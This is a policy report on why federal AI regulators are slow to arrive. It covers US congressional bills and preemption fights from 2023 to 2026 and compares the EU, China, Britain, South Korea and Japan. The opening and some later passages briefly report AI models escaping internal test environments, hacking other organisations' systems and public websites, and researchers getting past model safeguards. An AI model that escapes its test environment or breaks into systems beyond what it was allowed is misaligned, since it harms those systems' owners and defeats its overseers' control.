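In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of internal test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Then on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, PBS reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

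More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg finds little new in Coxon's argument and attributes much of the difference to timing. In February and March 2026, polls had begun to show majorities opposed to data centres, so Coxon was addressing a public that already distrusted the industry.

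Lichtenberg also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable the more often they hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon is right. A cascade may also make agreement look broader than it is, and a view count is an especially poor measure of agreement because it includes people who read the post and thought it was nonsense.

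The incidents of the summer probably mattered too, at least to legislators. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their year-old bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, their letter cited AI agents hacking into public websites and systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings revived several such bipartisan proposals, including one to require a human-operated "kill switch". As in 1937, there were many proposals. One senator was preparing a ban on superintelligence, and a House member's five-step plan included a new federal agency, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Legislators had to choose among very different remedies, most of which would not have created a regulator.

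The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety requirements. In Kingdon's terms, the title was only partly right, because the agenda window had opened but the decision window was still mostly shut. The problem had wide attention and proposals existed, but leaders whose support was needed lacked the political will to act. Solender reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled no action before a six-week recess that would last until after the election, and that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

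Congress had created no AI regulator by early December, but three months is too short to judge. A law that took as long after the shock as the drug law did would pass in May 2027, and one that took as long as the consumer finance law would pass in July 2028. Bills that haven't passed by early January expire with the old Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If attention to AI has faded by then and the new bills stall, the autumn of 2026 will look like the Equifax breach. If one passes in 2027 or 2028, people will probably remember Coxon's resignation as the turning point, even though the incidents, the data centres and the election will also have contributed.

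### The costs of legislating in a crisis

A law written soon after an accident may fit that accident too closely. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, and from 2006 to 2025 American airports made most passengers take off their shoes. An AI law about agents that escape from test environments could do little about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. DeLeo and colleagues add that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it. Many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

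People with other aims also exploit crises. Edison's company used a series of deaths from overhead electric wires in New York to campaign against alternating current. The sensible remedy was to bury all high-voltage wires, which the city did, though Edison argued against it. Gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, also encouraged the public's fear.

Roberta Romano argues in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that a crisis can reduce scrutiny of ready-made proposals, allowing bad ones to become law. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, a few weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud, and the Senate's final vote was 99 to 0. According to Romano, the Act's rules on company boards and auditors were old ideas that advocates had ready, and most research available at the time suggested they wouldn't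 work.

But the same Act created a new regulator for company auditors, who had previously policed themselves. John Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, expected this body to bring long-term benefits. The drug law of 1938 has an even better record. Its requirement to show safety before sale applied to all new drugs, not only to those dissolved in antifreeze, and it helped the FDA keep thalidomide off the American market. A law passed in a crisis can therefore work well if it addresses the general weakness the accident exposed. Writing such a law takes some preparation, because in the weeks after an accident people know much more about what went wrong than about what could go wrong next.

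### What if the first disaster is too large?

Relying on a crisis to speed up regulation assumes that people will still be able to respond afterwards. Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for threats to humanity's survival, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on that scale, a law passed eight months later would be too late to help.

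Smaller accidents seem likely to come before a catastrophe, as people often argue, and the events of summer 2026 support this. But a small accident helps only if it leads to a law in time. Suppose small accidents happen about once every two years and, without a regulator, a catastrophe would happen about once every twenty years. Suppose also that every small accident leads to a working regulator three years later, and that this regulator prevents the catastrophe. The chance of having the regulator in time is then about 78 per cent. If only one small accident in five leads to a regulator, as the record of ignored disasters might suggest, the chance falls to about 57 per cent.

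These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example also assumes that the danger stays constant. If the danger grows as AI systems become more capable, an accident that Congress ignores in 2026 could be a worse missed opportunity than the example implies, because the next accident may be much larger.

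## What has held up a federal AI regulator in the United States?

Congress has discussed an AI regulator since May 2023 and still hasn't created one, mainly because its members disagree about whether AI companies need binding safety rules and whether a federal law should override state AI laws. The legislative calendar and competition between committees have added to the delay, but probably explain less of it.

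The recognition lag was short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI oversight less than six months later. If that hearing counts as formal acknowledgement, the agreement lag had reached about three and a half years by December 2026, compared with the seven years American aviation companies waited at the same stage.

### 2023 and 2024: proposals but no leading bill

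The industry was divided from the start over whether to create a new agency. At the hearing, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

Several senators liked Altman's idea, and by September two bipartisan pairs had proposed something similar. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted a commission to license the largest technology platforms, and Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined an independent body to license advanced AI models. Neither plan came to a vote.

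Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader controlled the Senate's schedule, wanted senators to learn about AI before legislating. He held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and union leaders, and in May 2024 published a roadmap with three senators from both parties. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), the roadmap set priorities for innovation, national security and limiting harm to workers and cybersecurity. The senators did not propose a regulator in it. They asked the existing committees to write the laws, but put no committee in charge and set no deadline.

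The committees produced little. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an AI accountability bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the full Senate never voted on it. In December 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney, who was about to retire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. That Congress had two weeks left to pass it.

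By then the politics had changed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, safety was a priority for many policymakers in 2023 and OpenAI openly supported licensing, but the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In May 2025 Altman, who had been the best-known supporter of licensing two years earlier, told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a company could release a model.

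### 2025: preemption without a regulator

Republican leaders next tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than 60 votes, because it used reconciliation, a procedure for budget matters. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the clause to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for reconciliation.

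The clause still failed. Seventeen Republican governors objected to it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but Congress passed the bill without it.

Both attempts would have taken away the only AI rules that defenders of state laws had and given them almost nothing in return. Some of them might have accepted preemption in exchange for a strong federal regulator, but nobody put such a deal to a vote in 2025.

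President Trump then acted alone. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked White House aides to draft a law that would override state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

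In March 2026, the White House published its blueprint for a federal AI law. The White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considered burdensome, and that it rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead of creating a new federal rulemaking body. Supporters of a new regulator now had to change Trump's mind or find enough votes to override a veto.

### June and July 2026: an attempted exchange

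In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have blocked some state laws for three years and, in exchange, given federal officials a permanent role in overseeing frontier models.

That role would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department that the Biden administration launched as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress had never formally authorised it, FedScoop notes, and the draft would have done so and provided $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would have licensed private auditors to inspect frontier developers, with a penalty of $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

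The override covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about how people use or deploy one, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. A state could still have restricted the use of AI in hiring, but it would have lost rules for developers, such as California's requirement that they publish summaries of training data.

The draft drew objections from most sides. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some in the industry considered the audits too aggressive.

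Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. It makes two concessions to the states. It limits the override to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it lets state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. In September, Roll Call still described the override as lasting three years, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill gives it no expiry date. If the override is permanent, the states would lose fewer powers than under the June draft, but for longer.

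The revision won some support. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had backed the June draft so that it could be improved. He said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the process had worked. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill was better, but still objected to preemption and criticised the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

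### September 2026: the Senate talks stall

Cruz and Klobuchar led separate negotiations in the Senate, which also involved Thune, by then the majority leader. When Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought AI safety into the headlines in September, their bill was the one most likely to advance that year, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

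Members of Congress could not agree on how far to regulate AI. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, thought the industry should work out its own rules first, and Congress could then put some of them into law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both positions and found that neither party had united behind a plan.

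On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said that a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, described the talks as at a standstill. Kennedy's bill, Hawley's safety bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence also lacked a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

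### November 2026: new majorities, same president

On 19 November, after the midterms, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats when it takes over both chambers in January. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require and eleven to help override a veto.

Winning over four Republicans seems feasible, since Hawley and several others already sponsor AI safety bills, but winning over eleven would be much harder. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. Unless he changes position, a strict bill could pass both chambers and still be vetoed.

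The election also changes who decides which bills get a vote. From January, a Democratic speaker will control the House agenda in place of Mike Johnson, who had said that companies could regulate themselves and slow down on their own if they wanted to. Schumer's office told Giella that senators had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI programme and would be ready to start in January.

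### What kind of regulator?

Supporters of federal oversight have proposed very different institutions:

| Proposal | Federal body | Main powers | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department | Write rules and license private assessors; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Overrides state rules on three subjects |
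| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Testing programme in the Energy Department | Test advanced models and fine developers that deploy without taking part | No override |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | None named in the sponsors' announcement | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency orders | States may set stronger rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | The federal ban would bind developers in every state |

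The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor with access to the developer's unredacted records.

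An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. Renewing a 90-day order requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. These enforcement powers fall well short of the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, because a developer wouldn't need permission to release a model.

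The bill has weaknesses that could slow the regulator's creation. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the position in a single line among its definitions. The sponsors' summary includes no budget for the position. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, which avoids a wait for Senate confirmation but makes the regulator less independent. CAISI's existing staff could give the regulator a head start, as wartime staff did in nuclear energy.

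Developers would also choose and pay their own assessors, much as steamboat owners did with inspectors under the law of 1838. To try to prevent the same result, the sponsors would have the Under Secretary license the assessors and congressional auditors report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry. The summary describes a power for the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for coverage but doesn't mention a power to lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress may have to amend the law.

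Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do secret work on nuclear weapons. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in testing before deployment and fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so the bill postpones part of the decision about a regulator. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that the bill would add process and make sure the testing continued. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because the public could see the work, which would otherwise be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

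The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes requirements close to those of the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports, outside review and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The main difference is that Jacobs calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November, so a formal bill may not come soon.

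Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes their bill, which would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a cabinet department. Congress has created only one new department since 1989, the Department of Homeland Security, a year after the September 2001 attacks. For the new Congress, Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The narrower ban seems more achievable, partly because Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have suggested similar ones.

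Some of these proposals conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. Congress would have to rewrite at least one of the bills to pass both.

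### The dispute over state laws

The case for preemption is that developers usually train one model for the whole country. If California and New York required different safety tests, a developer would have to satisfy both, and a mistake by either state could affect users everywhere. Peters calls for uniform standards instead of separate rules in fifty states. This argument is strongest for companies just above the threshold, which can least afford to comply with several sets of rules.

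Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will replace good state laws with a weak federal one. If the federal law proved inadequate, states couldn't fill the gap, and Congress might take years to fix it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say its override is aimed at existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so these states would give up those laws in exchange for a federal office that has yet to be created.

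A law could reduce this risk by delaying the override until the federal regulator had staff and rules in force. The June draft protected the states in a different way, by ending the override after three years unless Congress renewed it. But an expiry date gives companies less of the certainty they want from preemption.

Delay makes the dispute harder to settle. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want preemption and gives the states more to lose from it. In 2025, Congress rejected a proposal for ten years of preemption with no regulator, and that proposal would probably have even less support now.

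### The case against a new agency

Critics of a new agency often accept that AI needs some regulation but would rather leave it to regulators that already know their industries. The FDA knows how doctors use medical devices, and banking regulators know how lenders make decisions. A new agency would have to learn all this or negotiate with the bodies that have the expertise. Existing agencies can also act immediately.

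The export-control order of June 2026 supports the point about speed. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the Commerce Department then told the company it would need licences to export them. Mills describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

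Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that new limits on AI might work through export controls and product liability, the law that lets people sue the maker of a harmful product. Courts already exist to hear these lawsuits, but the suits usually follow an injury, so they protect poorly against a catastrophe.

Other critics worry about competition with China. Johnson argues that a moratorium on AI development would make the US lose its lead. His objection to the Sanders–Casar bill is reasonable, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which would let development continue unless officials found an imminent danger. Cruz favours light regulation and in 2025 proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from existing federal rules.

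Existing powers have limits, though. Export controls are designed for sales and transfers abroad, and don't require a company to report an accident in its own laboratory. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited frontier developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments, but Mills notes that it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. A later president could also cancel it. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* points out that only Congress can fund CAISI. The argument for relying on existing regulators is therefore strong for ordinary uses of AI, such as medicine and lending, but weaker for the dangers of frontier models before release, which no existing agency clearly oversees.

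### Which committee would be in charge?

Van Hollen notes that AI is relevant to every standing committee in the Senate, and each can claim part of a broad AI bill. Committee claims also overlap in the House, which sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill was still pending in Energy and Commerce as of LegiScan's last entry.

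The choice of regulator also affects which congressional committees gain power. The commerce committees would probably supervise a regulator in the Commerce Department, whereas an Energy Department programme would strengthen the energy committees. A senator may therefore dislike a bill partly because it gives power to someone else's committee.

Several Democrats want a new committee to bring this work together:

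- Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September, as reported by Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a particular subject.
- Hickenlooper (2026) asked both candidates for majority leader to consider one, in the letter of 19 November.
- Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running against Schumer for that job, wants a joint committee with members from both chambers. Van Hollen also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.
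- Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modelled on the nuclear committee of 1946.
- Lieu has privately suggested a select committee for the House, Solender reports.

Schumer's plan relies on the incoming committee chairs. It resembles the 2024 approach, which produced no law, but the chairs now have detailed bills to work from and a leader who has promised to make AI a priority. Existing committees also have staff and can start immediately. Hickenlooper says a select committee would "complement" their work, which suggests that senators worry about losing power to it.

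Cruz has kept the Senate negotiations in the Commerce Committee, and a new committee wouldn't address his main objection, which is to heavy regulation. It might not help Democrats much either, because Cantwell, who already wants strict standards, would normally become chair of Commerce in January.

Whether a special committee saves time depends on its powers. A House select committee on climate change, created in 2019, couldn't write laws, so it published hundreds of recommendations for other committees to act on. But in June 2002, the House gave a select committee the job of combining other committees' advice into a bill for the Department of Homeland Security, and the House passed that bill about five weeks later. The president's support and the recent attacks of 2001 helped it pass quickly, so an AI committee should expect slower progress. The existing committees also kept much of their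 authority, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the new department's leaders had to answer to.

A joint committee with the power to write laws would reduce rivalry the most, but both chambers would have to agree to create it, and opponents in the Senate could require 60 votes. A select committee in the House is easier to create because the majority can include it in the rules it adopts in January. By late November, 16 Democratic senators publicly supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, and about 31 were undecided, according to a count that Giella cites. The choice between the two approaches was also still open.

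### Substance or procedure?

The preemption dispute would have disappeared if everyone had agreed on the content of the law. In 2025, supporters of preemption used a budget bill to avoid the 60-vote rule, then tried a defence bill that was certain to pass. They lost both times even though the procedures favoured them, so the disagreement must have been about substance.

The Senate talks of 2026 were similar. Cruz ran the committee and Thune controlled the floor, so the Republicans who wanted a bill could have scheduled a vote on one, but they couldn't agree on its content with enough Democrats. Some Republican leaders mentioned the shortage of time before the election, but Congress often finds time for a bill that both parties want.

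The FRONTIER Act never came to a vote in the House, so nobody knows whether it had a majority there. Speaker Johnson's decision not to act before the election was procedural, but it also reflected a belief that companies can police themselves. Because the Speaker controls the agenda, that view prevailed without a vote to show how many members shared it.

Procedure probably mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when the other obstacles were smaller than they are now. Several senators from both parties wanted an oversight body, OpenAI was asking for one, and states had passed few AI laws that a federal law might override. Schumer spent a year on forums and a roadmap, then left the work to committees with no shared plan. Even a faster process might have failed, because a law would still have needed votes in a Republican House and the industry was divided over licensing.

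The main bipartisan House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, now have similar safety requirements and differ mostly over state law. If their sponsors agree on that in 2027, the main remaining obstacle will be a president who opposes mandatory rules. If Democrats instead spend the year arguing over which committee should write the bill, procedural disputes will be more to blame for the delay than they have been so far.

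## How long have Europe, China and other governments taken?

China had binding rules for AI chatbots eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Union took 44 months to gain the power to fine the companies behind such systems. Britain, like the United States, still has no comparable law after four years. But China has spent three and a half years on a general AI law without finishing it, so its speed depends a lot on the kind of rule.

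The table gives each wait in months, starting from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A negative recognition lag means work on an AI law began before the release. If a wait hasn't ended, the table counts it up to early December 2026.

| Measure | Recognition lag | Agreement lag | Set-up lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | −19 | 37 | 26 | 44 |
| China, generative AI rules | 4½ | 3 | 1 | 8½ |
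| China, general AI law | 6 | 42 so far | not begun | 48 so far |
| Britain, promised AI bill | 4 | 44 so far | not begun | 48 so far |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | −28 | 53 | 13 | 38 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 5 | 25 | 3 | 33, without penalties |

A single start date makes the rows comparable, but it also makes the EU and South Korea look faster than they were, because both had already been working on AI laws for years by then. The EU took 63 months from its first bill, and South Korea took 66.

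### The European Union: 37 months to agree, 26 to start enforcing

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments meet, then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after a late dispute over general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the original proposal had left these models out. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024.

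Bargaining between the Parliament and the Council took only about six of the 37 months. Each institution spent much longer agreeing on its own position.

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The office is part of the Commission, so no legislature had to vote to create it, and it already had a legal basis and a budget by the time the AI Act passed.

Even with this head start, enforcement came late because legislators had staggered the start dates. Companies that make general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).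 *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) said the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On a strict reading, the EU's set-up lag has not ended, because questioning companies is not the same as opening a formal case. Other parts of the system are further behind. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026, at its second meeting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission has also faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

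Outside the rules for general-purpose models, national authorities handle most of the Act's enforcement. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a supervisor for rules that had just taken effect, so Danes had no national body to complain to. The time it takes to set up enforcement of an EU law can therefore differ across the 27 member states.

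In May 2026 the EU also agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties will start in August 2028. Technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so agreeing to it took about six months, compared with 37 months for the rules themselves. The high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

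### China: quick rules and a slow law

China made its AI rules quickly through an existing regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content. The national legislature was not involved. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how the CAC drafted the rules with help from outside experts and then had other ministries co-sign them.

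| Rules on | Draft | Final version | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made images, audio, video and text) | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 |

None of these rules took more than ten months from draft to final version, but most of the wait came before the draft. Sheehan dates the Communist Party's alarm about recommendation algorithms to 2017, when it turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. The concerns then moved through the bureaucracy until 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), while regulators took stopgap measures and commissioned research. The first Party document to call for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes came out in December 2020. China took more than four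 years to get from the first alarm to rules in force, which is not much faster than the EU.

The generative AI rules are the exception. The CAC already had a registry where companies had to file details of their algorithms, and it had just finished the deep synthesis rules, which covered many of the same issues. It could therefore add chatbots to an existing system. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding for later rules.

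China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in June 2023 (Caixin Global, 2023). *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (Wininger, 2024) shows the draft on the plan again the following year, but the 2025 plan dropped it, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 42 draft laws listed is an AI law, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*.

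Chinese officials have been vague about how far along the work is. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation in March 2026. On 3 November an official of the national planning agency went further, saying China would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The official gave no date, and the 2023 plan had sounded at least as definite.

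The likely reasons for the delay are similar to those in the United States. A general law would have to divide authority among ministries, which Sheehan describes as constantly competing for influence. The CAC was the obvious choice to lead on online content, but it has a weaker claim to regulate self-driving cars or industrial AI. Chinese leaders also want their companies to catch up with American ones, which gives them a reason to avoid a broad law that might slow the industry.

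### Britain: a promise without a bill

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a policy paper on AI, which proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles within their own fields, with no new law or regulator. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won a large majority, the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's programme, said ministers would seek "appropriate legislation".

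No bill followed that year. In 2025 ministers delayed it again, and newspapers reported that they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. They later discussed a wider bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government had just had a long dispute with the House of Lords. Adding copyright probably made agreement harder, because it gave musicians and publishers a stake in a law originally meant to address dangerous models.

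The closest Britain has come to a dedicated regulator is a bill from Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the Lords, that would create an AI Authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it died when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025. Bills like this rarely become law without the government's support.

Parliament did pass a narrower AI law in the same period, the Automated Vehicles Act, which covers self-driving cars. It took about six months from introduction to royal assent in May 2024. As with China's rules on algorithms, the preparation took longer, as government legal advisers had begun reviewing the subject in 2018. The full system is not due to operate until 2027.

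### South Korea and Japan: general laws, modest powers

Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced the first AI bills in 2020. One combined version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, but it expired with that Assembly in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it by 260 votes to 1 in December 2024. The vote came less than two weeks after the Assembly impeached the president for declaring martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

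The Act gave a legal basis to a national AI committee chaired by the president and to an AI safety institute that had already opened. It assigned enforcement to the existing science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's rules are enforceable, but the fines are too small to worry a large company.

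Japan was quicker. The government convened an expert council on AI in May 2023 and sent a bill to parliament in February 2025. Parliament passed it on 28 May, even though the governing coalition had lost its majority in the lower house. The law, called the AI Promotion Act, created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which started work in September 2025. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member.

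The headquarters coordinates policy and isn't a regulator. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, and officials can investigate misuse and offer guidance, but there are no penalties. Japan therefore took 33 months to get a general law and a coordinating body, and its political lag has not ended.

### A study of six capability milestones

An analysis from June 2026, the same one that counted regulatory events before and after ChatGPT, also tried to measure these lags systematically. It followed six AI milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For each one it recorded three dates in China, the EU, Britain and the United States:

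- T0, when a developer announced or demonstrated the capability
- T1, when the government first formally recognised it
- T2, when a binding rule on it took effect

The time from T0 to T1 is the recognition lag, as defined in this report. The time from T1 to T2, called the response lag in the analysis, includes the whole agreement lag and the part of the set-up lag before the rule takes effect, but not any further wait for a body that can enforce the rule. For general-purpose models in the EU, for example, T2 is August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

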